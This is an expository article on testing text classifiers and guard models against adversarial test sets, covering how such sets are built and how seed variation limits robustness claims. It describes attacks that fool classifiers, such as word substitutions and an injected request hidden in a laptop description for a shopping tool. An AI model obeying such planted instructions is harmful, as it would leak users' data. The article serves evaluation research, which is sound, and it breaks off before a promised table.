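# Evaluating text classifiers on adversarial test sets: how variation across runs and settings limits claims about robustness

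## Text classifiers, adversarial test sets and the claim that one classifier is more robust

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. Researchers test classifiers on texts that people have already labelled, and report the share of correct answers or a related score. Many also use adversarial test sets, which consist of labelled texts built or selected to make classifiers fail. A classifier that scores higher on such a set is often called "more robust", meaning that it continues to give correct answers when the text is unusual or an opponent has tampered with it. Its lead may be only a point or two, and sometimes much less. The two scores alone are not enough to determine whether such a small lead justifies calling the classifier more robust.

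### Three kinds of text classification

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the usual way to build a classifier. People label a collection of documents by hand, and a learning algorithm uses them to fit a program that can label new ones. Their main example is sentiment analysis, where the label is the writer's attitude. Single words provide much of the evidence for the label. A review that complains of "awful pizza" belongs in the negative class, and one that praises "awesome caramel sauce" belongs in the positive class.

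Natural language inference is harder. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, MNLI, a large training collection for this task, pairs the premise "You outwitted me" with the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me", and the right label is contradiction.

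A guard model is a classifier that labels the prompts or responses of a language model as safe or unsafe. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 105,000 safe and unsafe prompts from 18 datasets. Some are easy to label, such as the harmless question "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" or an unsafe request for ways to get firearms illegally. In a less obvious case, a shopping tool returns a laptop description that contains an attacker's request to email someone the user's search history. Guard models can also mistake harmless prompts for unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives "how to kill a mosquito" as an example of a harmless prompt with a cue that looks unsafe.

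### Fine-tuning, seeds and hyperparameters

Classifiers of this kind often start from a language model already trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller labelled set for one task. For example, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) replace the model's last layer, which scores possible next words, with a classification head, a small layer that scores the classes. They then train for three passes through 20,000 labelled examples, changing the weights in small steps.

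The number of passes and the size of the steps (the learning rate) are hyperparameters, values that are set by the experimenter and not learned during training. Howe and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.00001 to zero over the course of training.

Training is partly random. The software draws the new head's starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it fixes both. Changing only the seed produces a different classifier from the same recipe. A run is one complete training under one seed and one group of settings, and a checkpoint is the weights that the experimenter saves from it. For some classifiers, the seed doesn't matter. Fomin's main ones are probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, and fitting them to the same data gives the same result every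 time.

### What a standard test set can miss

Before training, researchers usually set aside part of their labelled data as a development set, for choosing settings, and another part as a test set, for the final score. A standard test set therefore comes from the same source as the training data, which is its weakness, as Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) explain in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*. If the label happens to correlate with an irrelevant feature in that source, a classifier can predict the label from that feature and still score well, because the test set contains the same correlation. Researchers call a rule that relies on such a feature a shortcut.

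MNLI contains many of them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the contradiction label, meaning the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. A classifier that only looked for "never" would get the outwitting example right. A correlation in the data does not show that a trained model uses it, so Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected pattern while keeping the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's predictions changed. They confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT, a language model from 2018, and six for its successor, RoBERTa. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) surveys earlier experiments in which models received so little of the input that a person could only have guessed, yet still did quite well on inference and reading tasks.

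An adversarial test set can include examples where a cue that usually predicts the correct label predicts the wrong one. HANS, a test set for natural language inference, pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The premise doesn't entail the hypothesis but contains every word of it, so a classifier that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets the pair wrong.

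Guard models have the same problem today. Fomin tested a probe on new examples from the datasets it was trained on and got an AUC of 0.997. (AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.) When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out, the AUC fell to 0.912. This was partly because several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a prompt's source was enough to determine its label. However, a gap remained on datasets with both classes.

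*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a more extreme case. The guard model Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks, but 34% of 145 prompts that the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers suspect that the model was overfitted to the public benchmarks, or even that some of those prompts were in its training data. The two figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to rule out that the new prompts were harder for the model.

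### Scores, and the spread of scores

Suppose a hypothetical guard model classifies 1,000 prompts, of which 300 are unsafe. It flags 280 prompts, and 240 of those are unsafe. The model therefore has 240 true positives (TP), 40 false positives (FP), 60 false negatives (FN, unsafe prompts that it let through) and 660 true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90.0% |
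| Precision: share of flagged prompts that are unsafe | TP / (TP + FP) | 240 / 280 = 85.7% |
| Recall: share of unsafe prompts that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 240 / 300 = 80.0% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 82.8% |

F1 exists because accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" has an accuracy of 99.99% and a recall of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 from only one of them.

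Two further quantities describe how much scores move about. Say that someone trains the same classifier with five seeds and gets accuracies of 68, 70, 71, 72 and 74%. The mean is 71. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single score from that mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{9+1+0+1+9}{4}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The standard error is the uncertainty of the mean itself:

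$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2.2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}$$

More runs shrink the standard error. They do not shrink the standard deviation, which belongs to the training method and only becomes better known.

Accuracy is also a mean, with right answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0, so it has a standard error, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ examples. At 70% on 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.4 points. For Qwen3Guard-8B, which scored 34% on 145 new prompts, it is 3.9 points, which is large but far too small to explain a fall of 57 points.

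### One checkpoint, or a way of training

The claim that a model is more robust applies to one set of trained weights, whereas the claim that a training method gives more robust models applies to every model the method would produce, nearly all of which nobody has trained.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to explain the difference between choosing a classifier and choosing a learning algorithm. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells wants the best classifier it can find, because that classifier goes into the instrument. A company that sells an email program which learns each user's idea of junk mail wants the best learning algorithm, because the program will keep producing new filters after the sale. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make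 the same distinction between an "artifact" and a "procedure". They trained 25 versions of BERT from scratch because the public BERT is a single product of its procedure.

Researchers can easily mistake a difference between two trained models for a difference between the methods that trained them. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed this by comparing a training method with itself. For each of seven tasks in which a network labels the words of a text, they trained the same network 100,000 times, changing only the random numbers, and ran a standard significance test on pairs of the trained models. Since both models in a pair came from the same method, a sound way of comparing methods should report a difference in about 5% of pairs. The test reported a difference in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. Reimers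 and Gurevych do not blame the test, which checks whether one set of weights would beat another on more data of the same kind. Often one would, but the researcher makes an error by then crediting the method.

A claim about a particular checkpoint can still be legitimate. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that a leaderboard comparing the best model from each architecture gains nothing from extra seeds, since these only add weaker models to the comparison. Likewise, a firm choosing between two guard models to download doesn't need to know how they would have performed if trained with other seeds. But when a paper proposes a new training method, the claim is about the method, and a pair of checkpoints is weak evidence for it.

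### Five premises behind "more robust"

In an invented example, classifier A comes from a new training method and classifier B from an older one. On an adversarial test set of 1,000 texts, A scores 71.2% and B scores 69.8%, a gap of 1.4 percentage points, or 14 texts. The conclusion that A's method produces more robust classifiers depends on five premises.

1. The test set measures the robustness that the claim names. Howe and colleagues measure robustness as the attack success rate, the share of examples that the model classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. Accuracy on HANS is something else, and so is restraint with harmless prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the guard model WildGuard comes within 0.1 points of the best overall F1 but is right on only 77.03% of harmless prompts with unsafe-looking cues. Llama Guard 3 is right on 94.80% of those and lags on the datasets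 that mix safe and unsafe prompts. Which of the two is more robust depends on the failure one has in mind.

2. The gap would survive retraining. When McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times with different seeds, accuracy on one kind of HANS example ran from 0% to 66.2%, while accuracy on the standard set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. Dietterich counts the choice of training examples as a separate source of variation, so a strict version of this premise calls for new training data as well as new seeds.

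3. The gap would survive other reasonable settings, with equal tuning on both sides. If A's developers tried forty learning rates and copied B's from an old paper, the 1.4 points may measure their effort. Choosing the settings, or even the seed, by the score on the test set itself makes things worse; Ferrer and colleagues list this among the common mistakes that make results look too good.

4. The gap would survive new test examples made in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin ask whether an F1 lead of .04 on one test set makes it certain that A is better, and answer that it does not, because A might just happen to be better on those particular texts. That lead is nearly three times the size of this one, though on a different measure.

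5. The gap is large enough to matter. No significance test can settle this, and practice is loose. In *Safety Reconstructed* the paper's own model has the "best overall F1 score" at 84.91, against 84.83 for WildGuard. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) the paper's own models trail WildGuard by 0.9 and 1.8 points of F1 on one dataset, and the authors call the results "comparable". A lead of 0.08 counts as a win in one paper, and a deficit more than ten times as large counts as a tie in the other.

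A claim about checkpoint A alone does not depend on the retraining premise or on the part of the settings premise that concerns training. It still depends on the part that concerns the decision threshold or the wording of a prompt. A claim about the method depends on all five premises, and evidence for one does not support the others. For example, testing on a hundred thousand more texts would measure the gap between these two checkpoints almost exactly, but would not make it any clearer whether retraining with a new seed would reverse that gap. The following sections test the premises in turn, starting with what an adversarial test set measures.

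## How adversarial test sets are built and what a score on them measures

Researchers build adversarial test sets by filling in sentence templates, editing existing texts automatically, paying people to write texts that fool a running model, or changing a few words by hand so that the right answer changes. The method determines which failures end up in the set and how reliable the labels are. Two classifiers can therefore rank in opposite orders on two sets for the same task, even if every label in both sets is correct.

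### Templates

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to find out whether inference models rely on three shortcuts. A model with the lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. With the subsequence heuristic, it assumes this only for an unbroken run of words from the premise, and with the constituent heuristic only for a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. All three fail on some sentences:

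| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

A model can easily pick up such habits in training. In MNLI, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it.

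For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, producing 10,000 items per heuristic and 30,000 in total. Items from the same template are very similar, which affects how much scores on HANS vary. The template determines the label, so nobody has to label items individually. The researchers chose words that would form plausible combinations, and avoided verbs that MNLI rarely uses in the relevant constructions. They had trouble distinguishing "contradiction" from "neutral", so HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

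Four models, including BERT, were nearly always right when the answer was entailment, but most of their scores were below 10% when it was non-entailment. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% overall, the same as random guessing, so the failure is visible only in the score on the non-entailment half. That score also combines very different results. BERT got 39% of the items right where the premise joins two people with "and" ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% of those that swap subject and object.

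A higher score on the non-entailment half can also come with a lower score on the entailment half. SPINN, a model that takes the grammatical structure of a sentence as input, scored higher than two of the other models on the constituent items where the shortcut fails, but lower than all of them on the constituent items where it works. McCoy and colleagues attribute both results to SPINN's weaker tendency to assume that a clause inside the premise is true.

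### Automatic edits with a human filter

A program can also take a text that a model classifies correctly and alter it until the model's answer changes. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), using items from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Their test set, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 items. The edits include misspellings, synonyms, rephrased sentences and irrelevant additions such as a random web link.

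In one task, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. In one example, the question is "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?", and the sentence breaks off just before the number, so the right answer is no. Splitting "huge" into "hu ge" in the sentence made the models answer yes.

The editing programs targeted BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues discarded edits that fooled one of these but not the others. They also discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed in the set if at least four chose the original label.

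According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the body of the paper supports a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because the edit did not fool the other models or changed too many words, neither of which makes a label wrong. Of the examples that reached the crowd workers, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label from the original. So people rejected roughly half or more of the examples they saw.

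Some doubt remains about the items that were kept. A single annotator matched the majority label in 85% to 92% of cases, depending on the task, so an attentive person would not get 100% on this set either. Also, 1,760 of the 4,978 items did not go through the five-person check. These items either contain irrelevant additions or come from older hand-made collections, and Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition or already checked.

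### People writing against a live model

To build Adversarial NLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write examples that would fool a model. A writer receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis for which that label is right. The model immediately classifies the passage and hypothesis, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, with a third to break ties. Nie and colleagues discard the pair if the writer and the checkers still disagree.

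One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field". This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

The first of three rounds targeted a BERT model trained on MNLI and SNLI, an older inference collection. For the second, the researchers switched to RoBERTa and added the texts from the first round to its training data. For the third, they also added the texts from the second. In both later rounds, they trained several RoBERTa models with different seeds and picked one at random each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The test sets for the three rounds contain 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 pairs. Every pair is a confirmed error of the target model, and the three labels are equally common.

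The checking step removed about half of the model's apparent failures because the checkers did not agree with the writer's label. Over the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the pairs, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%.

The writers could use any kind of difficulty, so a score on Adversarial NLI, unlike a score on one HANS template, doesn't show what a model gets wrong. To address this, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, tagged the pairs in the three development sets by hand with the types of inference they require.

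### Functional tests and contrast sets

Functional tests check a classifier's capabilities separately, as software engineers test the parts of a program. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) describes CheckList, a 2020 toolkit for writing such tests. Its users list the capabilities a task needs, such as handling negation or the order of events, and write templates for each. Some tests are simple items with a known label. Others check that the classifier's answer stays the same after a harmless change, or that it changes when the label should. HateCheck is a suite of functional tests for hate speech detectors.

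AdvGLUE includes some CheckList items. In one, the question is "What is Tony's profession?", and the text says that Tony and Marilyn were both executives but that Marilyn is now an assistant. The text answers the question, but the models predicted that it didn't.

Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on 19 models trained to recognise duplicate questions. All the models scored above 89% on the standard test set, but their accuracy on the functional tests was as low as 51%. No model scored above 95% on even half of the tests. Separate scores for each test are more useful than a single total, because the total depends on how many tests the designers happened to write for each capability.

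To build a contrast set, an expert takes an item from an existing test set and makes small changes that usually change the right answer. For example, the expert could turn "I would happily watch it again" into "I would never watch it again". Matt Gardner and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2020, built contrast sets for ten datasets, and Gupta and colleagues cite their estimate that an expert can write about 1,000 examples in a week. The score is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. A model that gets each item right with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would be consistent on 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of sets of four. A fall from 90% accuracy to 66% consistency would therefore not by itself be a sign of a shortcut.

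### Fixed texts and repeated attacks

All of these sets are fixed, so every classifier is tested on the same texts. This makes results easy to repeat and lets researchers compare two classifiers item by item. However, the texts target models of a certain time, and a later classifier may have other faults. Running the attack again on each classifier is closer to what a real opponent would do, but it produces new texts every time, so no two classifiers are tested on the same set.

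The usual measure for a repeated attack is the attack success rate, which covers only the texts that the classifier got right before the attack. An invented example shows why texts that were wrong from the start don't count. Two classifiers face the same attack on 1,000 texts:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 450 | 360 |
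| Attack success rate | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 45% | 44% |

If every wrong answer counted as a successful attack, the success rates would be 55% for A and 56% for B, and B would look slightly weaker. But 200 of B's 560 errors were present before the attack. Excluding them isolates the effect of the attack, which is smaller on B.

The drawback is that the two rates cover different texts. A's 900 texts include at least 100 that B originally got wrong. If those are difficult texts that A only just gets right, they may also be the easiest to flip, so a more accurate classifier can have the higher attack success rate. Accuracy after the attack equals the original accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, so any two of these figures determine the third. In this example, A is ahead on one measure and B on the other, so either could be called "more robust".

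The rate also depends on what the attack is allowed to do. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) compared two programs that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler had the higher success rate in the published results because its rules about which replacements were acceptable were looser. When both programs followed the same rules, GeneticAttack had the higher rate. Under loose rules, GeneticAttack succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler on 91.1%. Under strict rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. A comparison of classifiers has the same problem if the attacks on them differ in their rules or in the number of attempts.

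### Test items chosen from one model's mistakes

Building a test set from the items a model got wrong affects any later comparison that includes that model or related models. Suppose classifiers A and B are each right on 90% of 10,000 texts, so each makes 1,000 errors, and they share 500 of them. If a researcher keeps only the texts that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the researcher selects by B's errors instead, the scores are reversed. Suppose someone then retrains A with a new seed, and the new version is equally accurate but repeats only 700 of the old errors. It scores 30% on the first set, 20 points behind B, although all three classifiers are equally accurate on the full 10,000 texts.

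Something like this happened in Adversarial NLI. Nie and colleagues report the following accuracies for two models trained on SNLI and MNLI only:

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (errors of this BERT model) | Round 2 (errors of RoBERTa models) | Round 3 (errors of RoBERTa models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa scores 47.6 points higher than BERT in the first round, where the writers attacked BERT, but lower in the second and third, where they attacked RoBERTa. The RoBERTa model in the table was not one of the models attacked, which had more training data, but it still scored below the 33% expected from guessing. The second-round difference is small for 1,000 items, but the third-round difference of 6.7 points on 1,200 items is harder to attribute to chance. Someone who saw only the third-round results would conclude that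 BERT is the more robust model.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect in a larger experiment. They used AFLite, a procedure that removes easy items from an existing set. AFLite fine-tunes an "adversary" model on a small part of the training data and uses it to convert every text into the model's internal representation. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of these representations, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats this until few such items remain. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with 18 adversaries on four datasets and tested separately trained versions of the same 18 models on every filtered set. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

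Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the models' ranking changed with the adversary. When the adversary and the tested model had the same pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

Phang and colleagues point out that some instability in the rankings is expected, because when all models score between 35% and 45%, a few items can change the order. This does not explain why models consistently rank lower on sets filtered with their own base model. The evidence is weaker for sets written by people, because only BERT and RoBERTa had served as targets. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added automatic word edits in a later version of the paper and again found that rankings depended heavily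 on the choice of adversary.

There is evidence that selecting items that fool the target models doesn't fully explain low scores. On AdvGLUE, ELECTRA averaged 41.7 and RoBERTa 50.2, even though RoBERTa was a target, ELECTRA was not, and ELECTRA scored higher on ordinary GLUE. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their items expose weaknesses that many models share, as they intended when they filtered for edits that fool several models. That filter reduces the effect of selection, but it used only versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

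### When the label is wrong

A classifier that reads an item correctly loses a point if the label is wrong. For a task with two labels, it is easy to calculate the effect of random label errors. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the label errors have nothing to do with the classifier's errors, a classifier with a true accuracy of $p$ will score

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e)$$

The gap between two classifiers is then multiplied by $1-2e$. With 10% of the labels wrong ($e = 0.1$), a true gap of 1.4 points would appear as 1.1. That would be tolerable, since the better classifier would still score higher on average.

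However, label errors in adversarial sets are systematic. An editing program stops when the model changes its answer, and sometimes the model does so because the meaning has changed. TextFooler turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success, though many readers would have switched too. If such an item entered a fixed set with its old label, it would penalise classifiers that respond to the change in meaning. A small share of these errors could change which classifier scores higher. Classifier A in the previous section led by 14 texts out of 1,000, while 5% wrong labels would affect 50.

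Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. A grammar checker found more errors after editing in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. The researchers then made TextFooler's rules stricter until people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. This cut its success rate against BERT on five datasets from 85–95% to 5–15%.

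The strict rules use similarity thresholds, which probably exclude some harmless replacements along with the bad ones, so more than 5% to 15% of texts may have a valid edit that fools BERT. The researchers also say that their rules won't suit every situation. But a 90% success rate under the loose rules clearly doesn't measure how often BERT misclassifies a text whose meaning has stayed the same.

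Gupta and colleagues estimated how often attacks change a text's true label. They ran five attacks on 19 models and had GPT-4 judge the edited texts, using 100 items from each of two datasets. On MNLI, three of the attacks changed the true label in about 40% of cases, and another did so more often. On a news classification task, the share was between 11% and 32%. These figures are rough, because an estimated 10% to 20% of GPT-4's judgements were wrong. The difference between the tasks is still plausible, since changing one word can easily undo an entailment but is less likely to change the topic of a news article.

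They also proposed a stricter attack success rate, which counts an edit only if the true label stays the same and a separate detector doesn't flag the text as an attack. For TextFooler against one GPT-2 model on MNLI, this lowered the rate from 94.9% to 6%. The detector was trained on ordinary texts and TextFooler's edited versions of them, which favours the defence. The drop also combines the effect of excluding edits that change the true label with the effect of excluding those the detector flags, and the two should be reported separately.

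Filtering tends to select texts that people disagree about even though nobody has edited them. MNLI and SNLI keep five annotators' labels for each test item. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries left items on which these annotators had agreed less. They could not tell whether the items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, scoring against the majority label makes the comparison depend on the items where that label is least certain.

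### Which sets still separate classifiers

A test set with perfect labels is still useless for comparing classifiers if every classifier does well on it. Gupta and colleagues collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and averaged the results over three seeds.

In 14 of the pairings, where the test data came from a different source than the training data, at least one model scored above 90% on its own standard test set and lost no more than 3 points on the test set from the other source. Gupta and colleagues chose the 3-point margin to allow for random variation. They advise against further robustness research on these pairings because there is little left to improve.

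For sets built to be difficult, they looked at the best score of any model with at least 85% on the standard test set. Sentiment classifiers had almost no trouble, with 94.5% or more on every set. The results for inference varied:

| Test set | Best accuracy in 2023 |
|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% |
| Breaking NLI (single-word replacements) | 97.9% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% |
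| Adversarial NLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0%, 53.5%, 49.6% |

These figures are from 2023 and do not cover the much larger models released since, so some of the difficult sets may have become easy. But they show that parts of one test set can become too easy at different times. The best models had no room left to improve on the lexical overlap items, while their scores still differed on the other two parts of HANS. Averaging all three parts would make those differences look smaller.

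Training data also affects scores on HANS. Gupta and colleagues trained one model on WANLI, a newer inference dataset of higher quality. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set but did not fail badly on any part of HANS. So when two classifiers differ in both method and training data, the data alone may explain why one scores higher on HANS.

A hard test set can also fail to separate classifiers. The filtered MNLI sets of Phang and colleagues were very hard, and the models' scores were so close together that their ranking meant little. A set separates classifiers well when their scores are neither near the top nor bunched just above chance.

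### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block sentences in which a character in a story gets hurt. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested whether training on the classifier's failures would make it more reliable. The baseline was trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then looked for injurious texts that the classifier would accept as safe. In three steps, the researchers added 1,492 texts written by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases and 4,904 texts that contractors had rewritten with the help of software. At each step they removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts to keep the training set the same size.

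Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness mainly by how long contractors needed to find a new failure. With the software, the average rose from 13 minutes for the baseline to 26 minutes for the final classifier, and without it from 20 to 44 minutes. The 95% confidence intervals for the times without the software, 16 to 24 and 31 to 67 minutes, do not overlap. The later classifiers also caught more of the texts written to fool earlier ones. On 100,033 new ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 were injurious, each of the four classifiers missed two or three injurious ones. They conclude that the extra training did not worsen performance on ordinary excerpts, but with so few misses, the test could not have shown an improvement.

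The team later thought its first account of the project had been too positive. The researchers suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to spot signs of texts produced by their own attacks, which would make it wary of those texts but no better at recognising injuries elsewhere. Their robustness test could not rule this out, because the contractors attacked the final classifier with the same software that had produced part of its training data. The contractors also tended to submit borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implies, so the 26 minutes mostly reflect how long it took to find a borderline failure. After the paper appeared, a researcher found a flagrant failure in about 40 minutes.

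The team thought more rounds of attack and retraining would have helped, because texts with recognisable signs would no longer have got past the classifier and the contractors would have had to find other ways to fool it.

Adversarial NLI has a partial check for this problem, because some of the people who wrote its test items contributed nothing to the training data. Before training on any adversarial texts, the BERT model of Nie and colleagues scored 19.8% on the whole test set and 19.9% on the items by these separate writers. After training on all three rounds, it scored 50.5% and 46.3%. For RoBERTa, the two scores were almost the same before this training and 4 points apart after it. The models had apparently learned something about how particular people write. Most of the improvement carried over to the separate writers, since BERT gained 26 points on their items and 31 on the whole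 test set, but these writers were also trying to fool the same target models.

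## How much scores vary between training runs

Claiming that a training method makes classifiers more robust assumes that it would still have the lead after retraining. To check this, researchers train the same classifier several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the scores. The standard deviation is usually a few tenths of a point on large standard test sets, but several points on some adversarial ones. On narrow subsets of those adversarial sets, the best and worst runs can differ by more than 60 points.

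### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy and colleagues did the most runs, training 100 BERT classifiers on MNLI. Every run started from the same public BERT weights and made three passes through the same training data, so the runs differed only in their random seed. The researchers tested each classifier on HANS and on 9,815 standard MNLI examples held out from training.

On the standard examples, all 100 accuracies lay within 1.2 points of one another, but the individual answers varied more. On average, two classifiers gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526, some of which are arguably mislabeled. On the remaining 28%, whether a classifier was right depended on the seed, but they all got about the same number right.

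They did not cancel out on HANS. The following figures are for items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so the right label is non-entailment:

| Type of HANS item | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Lexical overlap: phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
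| Lexical overlap: relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Lexical overlap: two people joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |
| Constituent: clause after "unless" and similar words | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |

A researcher who trained only one of these classifiers could have found that BERT never detects when subject and object are swapped, or that it detects the swap two times out of three. Standard accuracy would have been about 84% either way, so the researcher could not have used it to tell which kind of classifier they had.

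McCoy and colleagues describe scores in five of the six HANS categories as reasonably consistent across runs. Scores are steady in the three categories where the shortcut works because nearly every run gets nearly everything right, with accuracies from 93% to 100%, and on the subsequence items where it fails because nearly every run gets them wrong. In both cases, the consistency is not evidence that BERT reliably learned the relevant grammar.

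The average for the constituent category also conceals much of the variation between runs. On sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not entail that the senators ran, accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% across runs. The category average varies much less because it includes other constructions on which no run got more than 3% right.

Earlier experiments found similar variation in smaller networks. McCoy and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which 50 copies of a network learned to replace symbols. All 50 scored above 99% on standard test items, but on the most variable of the harder sets, accuracy ranged from almost zero to over 90%. In that experiment and others like it, researchers deliberately left certain kinds of examples out of the training data. Nobody designed MNLI to mislead a model, so the BERT result is more relevant to ordinary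 practice.

### Ten seeds on fifteen test sets

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained eight inference models with ten seeds each to test whether HANS was a special case. Six were the base and large versions of the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which all shared one group of hyperparameters. The other two were versions of ESIM, an older network. The researchers trained all eight on the combined training data of MNLI and SNLI, then tested them on three standard sets and twelve adversarial ones.

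Six of the adversarial sets belong to the Stress Test, a collection of altered MNLI examples. Each set targets one possible weakness, such as spelling errors, negation or reasoning about numbers. On the numerical set, the highest and lowest of ten runs were about 10 points apart. On HANS as a whole, they were about 4 points apart. Means and standard deviations for three of the models show how much the sets differ:

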